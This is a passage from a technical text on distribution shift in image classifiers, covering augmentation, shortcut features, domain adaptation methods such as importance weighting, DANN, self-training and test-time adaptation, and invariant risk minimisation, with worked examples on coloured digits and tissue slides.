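A developer can train a network to produce variation between conditions instead of writing a formula for how colours vary. Robey (2024), in *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*, trained image-to-image networks on the source conditions, including the Camelyon17 hospitals, to redraw an image as if it came from another condition. This is useful when the difference between two hospitals involves more than the dyes.

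The method has two weaknesses that a simple colour change lacks. A generator trained only on images from the source hospitals has no examples of a new hospital's stain. The generator can also alter the tissue while changing the style. If it smooths away a tumour's irregular nuclei, the copy keeps the label "tumour", which is now wrong.

Repainting every training picture can also reduce accuracy on ordinary photographs. In *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2023) tested a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet photographs repainted by style transfer, which gives one picture the textures of another. It was 60.1% accurate on ordinary photographs, compared with 76.1% for a network trained on the originals.

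### Distortions missing from training

Augmentation remains one of the main remedies for noisy or blurred images, and *Suppress and Diversify* (2026) credits it with consistent improvements. Training on one distortion may not help with another, though. In *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018) trained residual networks on distorted photographs in 16 classes. Each network did better than people on the distortion it had trained on. But a network trained on salt-and-pepper noise performed at chance on uniform noise, even though the two look much alike to people. Salt-and-pepper noise turns random pixels black or white, while uniform noise changes every pixel by a random amount.

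Training on more distortions did not solve the problem. Networks trained on every distortion except one of these two types of noise had 11% to 14% accuracy on the missing type. Chance is about 6%, and a network trained on that noise scored over 70%.

Those networks had learned from a fairly small set of photographs. Today's large models train on pictures from the web, which already include blur, noise and compression, so the old tests no longer show how a model handles distortions it hasn't seen. *LAION-C* (Li, Klein and colleagues, 2025) therefore introduces six distortions that rarely occur online, such as rebuilding a picture as a mosaic of other pictures or covering it with stickers. A large vision transformer that was 99.8% accurate on the undistorted photographs scored 45.2% on the mosaics and 24.6% on the stickers. After further training on all six distortions, it scored 80.6% and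 67.4%, while its accuracy on undistorted photographs barely changed.

Networks handle distortions better than they did in 2018, when people outperformed them on ten of twelve, narrowly on three and by a larger margin on seven. On six new distortions, the best models matched or beat the best of 19 human volunteers, mostly without any training on those distortions. Training on the exact distortion can still bring large gains, but a broadly trained model no longer drops to chance without it.

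### Several shortcuts at once

Removing one shortcut can leave a network free to rely on another. In UrbanCars, the background and a second object each match the type of car in 95% of the training pictures. Li, Evtimov and colleagues measured how much accuracy fell, compared with the training conditions, when one or both did not match:

| Training | Background differs | Object differs | Both differ |
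|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | −15.3 | −11.2 | −69.2 |
| CutMix | −45.0 | −4.8 | −86.5 |
| CF+F | −16.0 | +0.4 | −19.4 |
| Last Layer Ensemble | −2.1 | −2.7 | −5.9 |

CutMix is a generic augmentation that pastes a piece of one picture into another. It reduced the networks' dependence on the object but tripled the loss from an unusual background, perhaps because a pasted piece often hides the small object but rarely the whole background. CF+F, an augmentation meant to remove shortcuts, eliminated the networks' dependence on the object but barely changed their dependence on the background.

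They found a similar trade-off in ImageNet. Many training pictures of cartons carry a Chinese watermark, and adding a watermark to every test picture lowered a ResNet-50's accuracy from 76.1% to 49.4%. Augmenting with repainted textures made the network depend less on texture but seemed to make it depend more on the watermark, which now raised accuracy on cartons by 36 points instead of 30. That difference is only three pictures, because ImageNet has 50 test pictures per class. Across all classes, the watermark lowered accuracy by nearly the same amount with the augmentation as without it (25.9 points instead of 25.4). The evidence from CutMix is much stronger.

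Similarly, if random recolouring of tissue slides makes the stain useless for identifying a hospital, the network may instead rely on the texture and compression differences that Howard and colleagues found in normalised slides.

Li, Evtimov and colleagues propose the Last Layer Ensemble, which trains a separate final layer for each augmentation. A small classifier estimates which kind of change an image shows and gives more weight to the matching layer. On ImageNet, the ensemble cut the loss caused by the watermark to 6.2 points and also reduced the dependence on texture and background. A single final layer trained on all the augmentations together cut the watermark loss to 6.7 points, but reduced the dependence on texture and background by less. Both versions require the developer to know every shortcut in advance.

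### Colour and context that matter

Augmentation gives each altered copy the same label as the original. This does harm when the alteration should have changed the label, as it might when recoloring a lemon green makes it look like a lime.

Randomly varying the stain in training images can hide a useful difference between tissues if the variation is too large. Suppose tumour nuclei contain 1.5 units of haematoxylin and healthy nuclei 1.0. Multiplying these amounts by random factors between 0.8 and 1.2 gives ranges of 1.2–1.8 and 0.8–1.2, so darkness still separates the two. Factors between 0.5 and 2 give ranges of 0.75–3.0 and 0.5–2.0, which overlap so much that most of the difference is lost unless an image contains both kinds of nuclei for comparison.

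Tellez and colleagues took the middling results with greyscale images as evidence that colour helps to classify tissue. Yet training with strong changes of hue and saturation, which can turn a slide almost any colour, worked well. Both results make sense if classifiers rely on the contrast between colours within an image. Shifting every hue by the same amount keeps blue nuclei distinct from pink cytoplasm, whereas converting to greyscale can make them identical.

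Viewpoint and context are much harder to simulate than colour. Rotating a photograph of a car's front does not show its side, because the camera never recorded it. Changing the context requires separating the object from its surroundings. Gao and colleagues could paste animals and bird calls into new settings only because they had outlines of the animals and boxes marking when and at what pitch each bird called. They also had to know which settings were plausible. Microscope slides are easier, since the tissue has no natural top or bottom and rotated copies are as realistic as the originals.

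### Simple augmentation under combined shifts

Given these limits, simple augmentation did surprisingly well in a large comparison of remedies. Jeon, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts*, trained more than 100,000 models with 26 methods. In five datasets, they controlled three kinds of shift, alone and together: an attribute such as colour could be correlated with the label in all but 1% of the training images, some of its values could be rare, or some could be missing. They also used iWildCam, the FMoW satellite images and Camelyon17, which have natural shifts.

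The simple augmentations were four standard packages of random image changes, including AugMix and AutoAugment. L2D instead learns its changes with a neural network. The table shows average accuracy for networks trained from scratch and for those that started from weights pretrained on ImageNet.

| Method | Controlled, from scratch | Controlled, pretrained | Natural, from scratch | Natural, pretrained |
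|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, standard training | 62.4% | 81.5% | 53.9% | 61.6% |
| ResNet18, simple augmentations | 69.8% | 83.7% | 51.2% | 68.3% |
| ResNet18, L2D | 66.4% | 82.6% | 52.7% | 68.2% |
| ResNet50, standard training | 60.1% | 82.6% | 52.6% | 67.8% |

Simple augmentation beat the methods designed for robustness on average over the controlled shifts. On the natural shifts, it helped only pretrained networks, and a larger network with standard training did about as well. When networks were trained from scratch, all four augmentation packages scored below plain ResNet18, although the differences are within or close to the margins of error. Standard augmentations can partly imitate the changes of colour, size and lighting that made up much of the controlled shifts, but they are less likely to imitate a new forest or a city in another part of the world.

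Jeon and colleagues also report that methods that help with one kind of shift tend to help with the others. The shifts in their study concern how an attribute is distributed (correlated, rare or missing), so this finding is compatible with the noise experiments, in which Geirhos and colleagues changed the type of distortion.

The conflict with UrbanCars is harder to dismiss, but average accuracy can rise even if a network depends on one feature as much as before, or more. The losses measured in UrbanCars imply that accuracy would average about 74% for standard training and 88% for CF+F on a test set containing every combination of car, background and object equally often. CF+F is clearly better by that measure, but its networks lost slightly more accuracy than those with standard training when only the background was unusual.

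## Adapting to a new condition with unlabelled data

A developer choosing an augmentation has to guess how the target will look. A hospital about to install a tissue classifier could instead supply its own slides, usually without labels. Domain adaptation uses such unlabelled data to adjust a classifier to the target.

Unlabelled slides from the target condition show which inputs occur there but not their labels, so every adaptation method has to assume some connection between inputs and labels.

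### Importance weighting

Importance weighting makes the source data resemble the target by counting some source examples more than others. If one kind of image is four times as common in the target as in the source, each source image of that kind counts four times in the training loss. With $P_S$ for the source distribution and $P_T$ for the target, the weight of an input is $w(x) = P_T(x)/P_S(x)$, and

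$$\mathbb{E}_{T}[\ell(f(x),y)] = \mathbb{E}_{S}[w(x)\,\ell(f(x),y)].$$

The left side is the loss the developer wants to lower, and the right side needs labels only from the source. The equation holds under covariate shift, where $P(Y \mid X)$ stays the same, as long as every kind of target input also occurs in the source.

The usual procedure has three steps:

1. Mix equal numbers of source and target images, and train a second classifier to tell them apart.
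2. If this classifier gives a source image a probability $p$ of coming from the target, set the image's weight to $p/(1-p)$. A probability of 0.8 gives a weight of 4.
3. Retrain the original classifier on the labelled source images with these weights.

Large weights make the result noisy. Suppose 900 of 1,000 source slides are pale and 100 are dark, while 90% of the target slides are dark. Each dark slide gets a weight of 9 and each pale one a weight of 1/9. The weighted average is about as noisy as an ordinary average over 123 slides. If three independent properties differed this much, it would be about as noisy as an average over two slides. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2020) note in *Self-training Avoids Using Spurious Features Under Domain Shift* that the amount of data needed can grow exponentially with the number of dimensions. Reweighting cannot correct for a target stain that never occurs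 in the source.

#### Why weighting fails on the coloured digits

In Colored MNIST, $P(Y \mid X)$ changes. The table represents each digit as a pair of cues, colour and shape, using the probabilities given earlier.

| | Share of source | Share of target | Weight | Colour right in source | Colour right in target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour and shape agree | 67.5% | 30% | 0.44 | 94.4% | 25% |
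| Colour and shape disagree | 32.5% | 70% | 2.15 | 65.4% | 3.6% |

Weighting gives more influence to the digits whose colour and shape cues disagree, but their labels still come from the source, where the colour cue is correct in 65% of disagreements. Weighting raises the colour rule's error from 15% to about 26% and the shape rule's from 25% to about 47%. It therefore widens the colour rule's lead, even though that rule's true error in the target is 90%.

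A developer can detect the reversal from unlabelled digits by assuming instead that shape is right 75% of the time, whatever the colour. Let $\pi$ be the unknown share of target digits whose colour is right. The two cues then agree in a share $0.75\pi + 0.25(1-\pi) = 0.25 + 0.5\pi$ of the digits. The observed share is 0.30, which gives $\pi = 0.10$, the true value.

*Beyond Invariance* (2022) presents a method of this kind. The method assumes that images with a given label and colour look the same in every condition and that only the frequency of each combination changes. It estimates those frequencies from as few as 64 unlabelled digits. In the calculation above, the margin of error for $\pi$ would be about 22 percentage points with 64 digits and about 8 with 512. The developer has to know in advance that colour is the property to track.

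### A bound on the target error

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, worked out how much a classifier's source error can reveal about its target error. Let $\mathcal{H}$ be the set of rules that training can choose from, and let $\varepsilon_S(h)$ and $\varepsilon_T(h)$ be the source and target errors of a rule $h$. Leaving out a term for sampling error, their bound is

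$$\varepsilon_T(h) \le \varepsilon_S(h) + \tfrac{1}{2}d_{\mathcal{H}\Delta\mathcal{H}}(S,T) + \lambda.$$

The divergence term, $\tfrac{1}{2}d_{\mathcal{H}\Delta\mathcal{H}}$, is the largest difference, over all pairs of rules in $\mathcal{H}$, between how often the two rules disagree in the source and how often they disagree in the target. Unlabelled data are enough to estimate it. The best joint error, $\lambda$, is the lowest sum of source and target error that any single rule in $\mathcal{H}$ achieves. Estimating $\lambda$ requires target labels, so in practice developers have to assume it is small.

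For the coloured digits, let $\mathcal{H}$ contain only the shape rule, the colour rule and their opposites. The bound for the colour rule then has these parts:

- Its source error is 0.15.
- Colour and shape disagree on 32.5% of the source digits and 70% of the target digits, so the divergence term is 0.375.
- The shape rule has the best joint error, $0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5$. The colour rule's errors add up to 1.05 and those of its opposite to 0.95.

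The total for the colour rule is 1.025, which gives no information because no error rate can exceed 1. The rule's true target error is 0.90. The bound for the shape rule is higher, at 1.125, although its true target error is only 0.25. The divergence term and $\lambda$ are the same for every rule in $\mathcal{H}$, so the bound is always lowest for the rule with the lowest source error.

The bound is more useful for mild shifts. If the source is the training set where colour is right 90% of the time and the target is the one where it is right 80% of the time, the bound on the colour rule's target error is $0.10 + 0.05 + 0.30 = 0.45$, while its true target error is 0.20.

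### Aligning the features

Feature alignment is meant to reduce the divergence term by training a network whose internal features have the same distribution in the source and the target. A classifier that works on the source features should then work on the target features.

CORAL, short for correlation alignment, compares simple statistics. If $\mu_S$ and $\mu_T$ are the average features and $C_S$ and $C_T$ their covariance matrices, which record how the features vary together, a typical objective is

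$$\text{source loss} + \beta\left(\lVert\mu_S-\mu_T\rVert^2 + \lVert C_S-C_T\rVert^2\right),$$

where $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty.

A domain-adversarial neural network (DANN) instead uses a second classifier to look for differences:

1. A feature network processes labelled source images and unlabelled target images.
2. A label classifier learns to predict the source labels from the features.
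3. A domain classifier learns to tell from the features whether an image came from the source or the target.
4. The feature network learns to help the label classifier and to hinder the domain classifier. To do this, the training program reverses the sign of the domain classifier's corrections before they reach the feature network.

The theory gives a reason for hindering the domain classifier. Ben-David and colleagues showed that a simpler version of the divergence equals $2(1 - e_S - e_T)$, where $e_S$ and $e_T$ are the best domain classifier's error rates on source and target images. The divergence is 1.6 if that classifier gets 10% of each wrong, and 0 if it can only guess. In Ben-David and colleagues' experiment with Amazon reviews, classifiers trained on product types at a greater estimated distance from clothing made more errors on clothing reviews.

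Alignment can work very well when only the surface changes. MNIST-M consists of MNIST digits blended with patches of colour photographs. *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (Musgrave, Belongie and Lim, 2021) reports that a network trained on plain digits was 57.7% accurate on MNIST-M, and that DANN raised this to 93.8%.

#### When alignment raises the target error

On Colored MNIST, alignment could make a network ignore shape altogether. About half of the digits are red in both the source and the target, so colour alone has the same distribution in both, as does shape alone. The domain classifier can distinguish source from target only by using the two cues together, so alignment pushes the network to drop one of them, and keeping colour gives lower error on the source labels. If only the colour rule and its opposite are left, the divergence term falls from 0.375 to 0, but the best joint error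 rises from 0.5 to 0.95.

*On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues, 2019) gives an example in which each input is a single number. Source inputs lie between −1 and 0, and those above −0.5 are positive. Target inputs lie between 1 and 2, and those below 1.5 are positive. The rule "positive between −0.5 and 1.5" classifies every input in both sets correctly. Adding 1 to every source input and subtracting 1 from every target input aligns the two sets perfectly, since both then fill the range from 0 to 1 evenly. But the positive examples are now in the upper half for the source and the lower half for the target, so any rule that classifies a value correctly in the source misclassifies it in the target.

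Differences in class frequency cause a more common problem. Suppose half of the source slides contain a tumour but only a tenth of the target slides do. If the features have the same distribution in both sets, a classifier will predict a tumour equally often in both. A classifier that is perfect on the source will therefore predict a tumour in half of the target slides and misclassify at least 40% of all target slides.

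Zhao and colleagues proved a general limit that also covers partial alignment:

$$\varepsilon_S + \varepsilon_T \ge \tfrac{1}{2}\left(d_{JS}(Y_S,Y_T) - d_{JS}(Z_S,Z_T)\right)^2.$$

$d_{JS}$ is the Jensen–Shannon distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and at most 1, $Y$ stands for the labels, and $Z$ stands for the features. The limit applies when the labels differ more than the features do. In the tumour example with perfect alignment, it implies that the two errors add up to at least 0.07, which is much weaker than the 0.40 from simple counting. *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* (2020) calls methods that align features and minimise source error "fundamentally flawed" when class frequencies differ.

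Zhao and colleagues tested DANN on three collections of digits whose class frequencies differed. Its target accuracy rose quickly for fewer than ten iterations, then gradually declined. Source accuracy kept rising, so a developer without target labels would have had no warning of the decline.

### What unlabelled data cannot settle

In the coloured digits, colour and shape agree for 30% of the target images. This happens if colour predicts the label correctly 10% of the time and shape 75%, but also if colour is still correct 85% of the time and shape only 21%. The unlabelled images look exactly the same in both cases, so no algorithm can tell from them which rule to use.

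Ben David, Lu and colleagues (2010), in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, proved more general results of this kind. They considered three assumptions: the source and target inputs have similar distributions, some available rule has a low error on both, and the shift is a covariate shift. If either of the first two fails, no algorithm without target labels is guaranteed to succeed, even if the other two assumptions hold. They also showed that importance weighting can greatly improve the result on one task and ruin it on another, even when both tasks supply identical training data.

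Covariate shift alone is too weak because, for example, a source with only pale slides contains no labels for dark ones.

Ben-David and Urner proved in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation* that the number of examples needed can grow without limit as the number of possible inputs grows, even under very strong assumptions. In some settings, however, most of those examples can be unlabelled ones from the new condition, so unlabelled data provably help there.

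### Self-training

In self-training, a classifier labels the target images itself and learns from its own answers:

1. Train a network on the labelled source images.
2. Use it to predict labels for the target images. Many versions keep only the confident predictions.
3. Train on these predictions, called pseudo-labels, as if they were correct.
4. Repeat with the updated network.

FixMatch takes the pseudo-label from a slightly altered copy of an image and trains the network to predict the same label for a heavily altered copy. Noisy Student fully trains one network, the teacher, before using it to label images. A second network, the student, then learns from those labels and can become the next teacher.

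Self-training assumes that the pseudo-labels are mostly right, at least where the network is confident. This is false for the ideal network on Colored MNIST, which is more than 90% confident only when colour and shape agree. If a developer kept only those predictions on the target digits, 75% of the pseudo-labels would be wrong.

Chen and colleagues studied a milder shift, in which colour predicts the label in the source but is unrelated to it in the target. They proved that self-training can then remove a linear classifier's dependence on colour. Suppose an image's score $z$ is a contribution from shape, to which colour adds or subtracts 1 at random. Training lowers $e^{-|z|}$, which is small when the classifier is confident.

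If shape contributes 3, the average loss is 0.077 with colour and 0.050 without it, so training reduces colour's influence. If shape contributes 0, the loss is 0.37 with colour and 1 without it, so training increases colour's influence. Self-training therefore works only if shape outweighs colour in most images from the start.

Their experiments followed this pattern. In a version of the task with ten digits and ten classes, colour matched the class in the source data with a probability of 0.95, and self-training raised the network's accuracy in the target from 82% to 91%. When the probability was 0.97, self-training lowered accuracy from 72% to 67%. On CelebA faces, where hair colour matched gender perfectly in the source, self-training raised accuracy at recognising gender from 81% to 88%.

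### Adapting during use

Test-time adaptation adjusts a classifier as each batch of target images arrives, without using the source data. A hospital can therefore adapt a classifier it bought even if it doesn't have the supplier's slides.

The simplest version recomputes the network's normalisation statistics on the new data. Many networks contain batch normalisation layers, which subtract a feature's mean and divide by its standard deviation. After training, the network normally keeps using the mean and standard deviation from the source. Suppose a feature had a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1 in the source, and a darker stain doubles every value. A slide that had a value of 3, one standard deviation above the mean, now has a value of 6. With the old statistics, this is normalised to $(6-2)/1 = 4$, which is extreme. With the new mean of 4 and standard deviation of 2, it is normalised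 to $(6-4)/2 = 1$, as it was before the stain changed.

This assumes that the shift mainly moves or stretches the features and that each batch has roughly the usual mix of classes. If a batch contains only tumour slides, subtracting its mean removes some of the signal that identifies tumours.

Entropy minimisation goes further and retrains part of the network. For an image $x$ to which the network gives probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_C$ over $C$ classes, the entropy is

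$$H(x) = -\sum_{i=1}^{C} p_i \ln p_i.$$

A widely used method called Tent refreshes the normalisation statistics and adjusts the scale and offset that follow each normalisation to lower the entropy of the network's predictions. Entropy is lower when the network is more confident. With two classes, it is 0.65 at 65% confidence and 0.23 at 94%. Like self-training, Tent reinforces the answers the network already gives.

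*Entropy is not Enough for Test-Time Adaptation* (2024) tested such methods on ImageNet photographs with 15 kinds of severe artificial corruption, on a version of Colored MNIST, and on Waterbirds, a dataset in which water birds mostly appear over water and land birds over land:

| Method | Corrupted photographs, accuracy | Coloured digits, worst-group accuracy | Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy |
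|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 18.0% | 20.1% | 64.9% |
| Tent | 43.1% | 9.8% | 54.1% |
| EATA | 47.8% | 18.0% | 52.4% |
| DeYO | 48.6% | 67.4% | 73.9% |

Tent more than doubled accuracy on the corrupted photographs but lowered accuracy on the worst groups in the other two datasets, where the network relied on a shortcut. EATA, which learns mainly from images with low-entropy predictions, had the same problem. In the worst group of Waterbirds, the quarter of images with the lowest-entropy predictions had the lowest accuracy, because the network was most confident when it followed the background.

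The paper's method, DeYO, adds a check that cuts each image into patches, shuffles them and measures how far the probability of the predicted label falls. If the probability barely changes, the prediction did not depend on the object's shape, and DeYO does not use that image to adapt the network. The developer has to know that shape is what distinguishes the classes. On tissue slides, whole nuclei might stay intact inside a patch, so the check may work less well.

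Tent's performance also depends on how the images arrive. In another test, on a network with a different kind of normalisation, Tent lowered accuracy on corrupted photographs from 30.6% to 24.7% when the mix of classes changed over time. The result was the same when images arrived one at a time.

#### Long runs

A hospital classifier may run for years, and over that time a method that learns from its own answers can accumulate mistakes. The survey *Continual Test-Time Adaptation in Computer Vision* (2026) reports that Tent's error on CIFAR-10 images can exceed 50% after ten rounds through a sequence of corruptions. Methods that regularly restore some of the original weights stayed stable.

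However, *When Test-Time Adaptation Helps, Harms, or Becomes Inactive* (2026) found no collapse on the same kind of pictures over 256 batches with six corruptions. Tent's accuracy on one type of noise even rose from 74.4% to 76.4% when that noise returned 160 batches later. The results may differ mostly because of test length, since ten rounds through a full set of corruptions probably take far more than 256 batches.

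*When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) describes the standard benchmarks as unsuitable for judging long-term stability and uses longer tests, including one in which each corruption gradually fades as another appears. Similar failures occur with text. In *CTTA-T* (2025), every existing method tested on long sequences of difficult language tasks collapsed as errors built up.

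One remedy, *RDumb* (2023), resets the network to its original weights at regular intervals, which also discards anything useful it has learned. Another common approach trains the network on pseudo-labels from a teacher whose weights are a slowly moving average of the network's own. According to *Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation* (2026), this works for runs of the usual length but does not prevent collapse in longer ones, because the teacher gradually picks up the network's errors. Freezing the teacher often prevented collapse but sometimes slowed adaptation.

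### Tests on realistic data

Researchers developed many adaptation methods on shifts such as the change from photographs to sketches. *Extending the WILDS Benchmark for Unsupervised Adaptation* (Sagawa, Koh and colleagues, 2021) tested them on eight datasets with more practical shifts and added 14.5 million unlabelled examples to those datasets. The unlabelled data came from the target itself for the tissue and satellite images, and from other cameras for the wildlife photographs. "Standard training" in the table includes ordinary augmentation but no unlabelled data.

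| Method | Tissue, accuracy at new hospital | Satellite images, accuracy in worst region | Wildlife, macro F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 82.0% | 34.8% | 32.2% |
| CORAL | 77.9% | 34.1% | 27.9% |
| DANN | 68.4% | 34.6% | 31.9% |
| Simple pseudo-labels | 67.7% | 33.7% | 30.3% |
| FixMatch | 71.0% | 32.1% | 31.0% |
| Noisy Student | 86.7% | 37.8% | 32.1% |
| SwAV | 91.4% | 36.3% | 29.0% |

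On the tissue images, both alignment methods and two of the three self-training methods did worse than standard training, which ignored the new hospital's 600,000 unlabelled images. The results for standard training had a standard deviation of 7.4 points between runs, so the smaller differences are uncertain. Noisy Student, the third self-training method, did better than standard training and was much more consistent. Sagawa and colleagues suggest that FixMatch does poorly because it updates its pseudo-labels from the start of training, when many are still wrong.

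SwAV, the best method on tissue, first trains a network on the unlabelled images to give similar outputs for altered copies of the same image, then trains it on the labelled slides, without aligning features or using pseudo-labels. However, Gao and colleagues' random stain changes reached 90.5% on Camelyon17 without any slides from the new hospital. If a developer can describe the shift well enough to simulate it, unlabelled target data may add little.

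No method clearly beat standard training on the other five datasets, which covered poverty maps, wheat, molecules and two kinds of text. The implementations do not seem to be at fault, because all the methods except CORAL improved results when the shift was from photographs to sketches. Training on the same extra satellite images with their true labels raised accuracy in the worst region to 58.7%, so the missing labels mattered a great deal there.

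Musgrave, Belongie and Lim found that published results overstated the benefit of adaptation even on standard benchmarks. They retested the methods from 20 papers, using the same networks and searching thoroughly for good settings. On Office-Home, which shows everyday objects in photographs, product pictures, clip art and paintings, papers from 2021 reported that the best methods beat an unadapted network by an average of 32.5 percentage points on the most favourable task. In the new tests, the largest gap was 12.7 points. Averaged over all 12 Office-Home tasks, the unadapted network was 62.6% accurate, the best method was 69.8% accurate, and seven methods did worse than no adaptation.

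#### Pretrained networks

The unadapted network in those tests was already pretrained on ImageNet, and stronger pretraining may reduce the benefit of adaptation even further. *PAS* (2026) cites an earlier study in which the best pretrained networks, without using any target data, beat the best adaptation methods. *Joint Contrastive-Adversarial Representation Learning for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2026) proposes an alignment method whose advantage appears mainly when networks are trained from scratch. With pretrained weights and a single source, a standard vision transformer scored higher than the proposed method on the benchmarks.

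Adaptation can still help when the target differs from the data the network was pretrained on. *Is Domain Adaptation Always Helpful?* (2026) froze pretrained language networks and trained only a small added part to classify text as positive or negative. When the target was SST-2, a set of film-review sentences similar to the source data, adaptation was unnecessary for networks of every size tested. When the target was financial news, aligning the features recovered much of the lost performance for general-purpose networks. For FinBERT, which was already specialised in finance, the safest method used the source labels to group similar examples. The study covers only two targets, so the pattern needs more testing.

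### Choosing settings without target labels

Every adaptation method has settings, such as the strength of the alignment penalty and the number of training steps. A developer with no target labels cannot check which settings work. Source accuracy is a poor guide, as Zhao and colleagues' digit experiments showed, and estimates of target accuracy made without labels can entirely miss a classifier's reliance on a shortcut.

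Published results often rely on settings chosen with target labels that a real developer would not have. Musgrave and colleagues examined the official code of 35 papers and found that 30 chose settings by accuracy on the full set of target labels. Of six papers that claimed to choose settings with particular label-free methods, five used the labels.

To measure how much this matters, they selected models with several label-free scores. One score, information maximisation, rewards a model that is confident about each image but uses all the classes equally often:

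$$IM = H\!\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} p_i\right) - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} H(p_i),$$

where $p_i$ is the list of class probabilities for target image $i$. On MNIST-M, the model with the highest score was 54.1% accurate, while the best available model was 95.2% accurate. On most tasks, the loss from choosing without labels was larger than the gap between DANN and the best method. Another score, which rewards tightly clustered features, selected models at chance level on every task, because a model that puts every image into one cluster gets a high score.

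On the coloured digits, information maximisation can favour a shortcut. A network that follows colour with 85% confidence scores 0.27 on the target digits and is 10% accurate, while one that follows shape with 75% confidence scores 0.13 and is 75% accurate. The developer would choose the colour network because its score is higher.

When the researchers fixed the adaptation method in advance and used a score only to choose its settings, some combinations of method and score lost as little as 1 to 3 points on average. Many others varied widely between tasks, so a developer could not know beforehand whether a given one would work. Sagawa and colleagues chose their settings with labelled data from a different hospital, which is realistic if the developer has labelled data from an additional hospital.

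### A few labelled target examples

Musgrave and colleagues point out that time and money lost to unreliable selection might be better spent on labelling target data. For the coloured digits, very few labels would be enough. On a random target digit, the shape rule is right and the colour rule is wrong 67.5% of the time, and the reverse happens 2.5% of the time. With five labelled digits, the shape rule would therefore classify more of them correctly than the colour rule about 98% of the time.

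Target labels do not necessarily lead to the intended rule, though. In this target, the reversed colour rule is right 90% of the time and the shape rule only 75%, so a developer with more labels and a free choice of rule would pick the reversed colour rule. That classifier would fail as soon as the colours changed back.

When there are too few target labels to train on alone, a developer can combine them with the source data by minimising

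$$\alpha\,\hat\varepsilon_T(h) + (1-\alpha)\,\hat\varepsilon_S(h),$$

where $\hat\varepsilon_T$ and $\hat\varepsilon_S$ are the errors on the labelled examples and $\alpha$ is the weight of the target. Ben-David and colleagues worked out which $\alpha$ gives the best guarantee. It rises with the number of target labels and with the distance between source and target. Past a certain number of target labels, the source data only do harm, however plentiful they are. In an illustration based on their review classifier, which used 1,600 words and phrases, that point came at about 3,130 labelled target reviews. The figure comes from a loose bound, so it is a rough guide at best.

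Retraining only the last layer may take less data, since that layer has far fewer adjustable numbers. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2022) trained a small network on digits in five classes and five colours, with colour correlated with class, then retrained its last layer on labelled digits with random colours. As long as colour had matched the class in fewer than 95% of the original training images, worst-group accuracy came close to that of a network trained without the correlation. Retraining reduced the last layer's reliance on colour because colour did not help predict the class of the new digits. Labelled slides from one new hospital would have the same effect only if that hospital's stain were unrelated to the diagnosis.

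## Training on several conditions at once

A supplier often has to finish a tissue classifier before the hospitals that will buy it can provide any slides, labelled or not, but it may have training slides from several other hospitals. Domain generalisation uses the differences between such source conditions to train a classifier for a target condition from which no data is available. It assumes that a relation between input and label that holds in every source condition will also hold in the target.

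### Invariant risk minimisation

In Colored MNIST, colour predicts the recorded label 80% of the time in one training set and 90% in the other, while shape predicts it 75% of the time in both. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM), the method that Arjovsky and colleagues built the task to test, uses this difference. It treats the network as two parts, a function $\Phi$ that turns an input into features and a final classifier $w$ that turns the features into an answer. The aim is to find features for which one classifier is the best choice in every training condition $e$:

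$$\min_{\Phi,\,w}\; \sum_e R^e(w\circ\Phi) \quad\text{subject to}\quad w \in \arg\min_{\bar w} R^e(\bar w\circ\Phi)\ \text{ for every } e.$$

$R^e$ is the average loss in condition $e$. This problem is very hard to solve because each constraint contains another optimisation problem. The practical version uses a penalty instead:

$$\min_{\Phi}\; \sum_e \Bigl[ R^e(\Phi) + \lambda\,\bigl\lVert \nabla_{w}\, R^e(w\cdot\Phi)\big|_{w=1} \bigr\rVert^2 \Bigr].$$

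Here $\Phi$ is the whole network, and $w$ is a number, fixed at 1, that multiplies its score. The gradient measures how much the loss in one condition would change if every score were scaled slightly up or down. It is zero when the network is neither overconfident nor underconfident in that condition. The setting $\lambda$ controls the weight of the penalty.

Suppose a rule follows a single cue and gives a score of size $z$ to the label the cue indicates, so its confidence in that label is $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. If the cue is right with probability $p$, the gradient is $z(\sigma(z)-p)$.

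- **Colour** is right 85% of the time on average, so the best single confidence is 85% and $z$ is 1.73. The gradient is 0.087 in the first training set, where the rule is overconfident, and −0.087 in the second, where it is underconfident. The squares add up to 0.015.
- **Shape** is right 75% of the time in both sets. With a confidence of 75%, the gradient is zero in both, so there is no penalty.

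Summed over the two sets, the colour rule's loss is still lower, at 0.85 compared with 1.12 for the shape rule. The penalty makes up for this difference only when $\lambda$ is about 20 or more, so with a $\lambda$ of 10 the colour rule would still have the lower total once the penalty is added.

The network that Arjovsky and colleagues trained with IRM was 70.8% accurate on the training sets and 66.9% on the test set, where colours are reversed. On the test set, the ERM network was 17.1% accurate and the greyscale network 73.0%. By the formula used earlier for the ERM network, the IRM network followed shape in about 88% of the images where the cues conflicted. It was not perfectly invariant, especially for its most extreme scores. The researchers suspect that too few images had such scores for the penalty to work well there.

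*Invariant Risk Minimization* suggests that whether IRM is likely to be worth using depends on where the labels come from. If people label images by looking at them, the relation between image and label is probably much the same everywhere, and ERM has a good chance of success. If the label comes from somewhere else, such as a biopsy of a patient whose X-ray is the input, the relation is more likely to vary. By this reasoning, IRM would be more useful for predicting microsatellite instability, which a separate laboratory test determines, than for recognising tumours that pathologists marked on the same slides.

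### How many conditions IRM needs

Two training sets were enough for the coloured digits, but real slides differ in many more ways. In *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020) analysed a model with two sorts of features. Invariant features have the same relation to the label in every condition, while the relation between the $d_e$ environmental features and the label changes between conditions. If there is unlimited data from each of $E$ training conditions and the observed data are a linear mixture of the features, the best solution to the IRM problem is the classifier that uses only the invariant features if and only if $E > d_e$.

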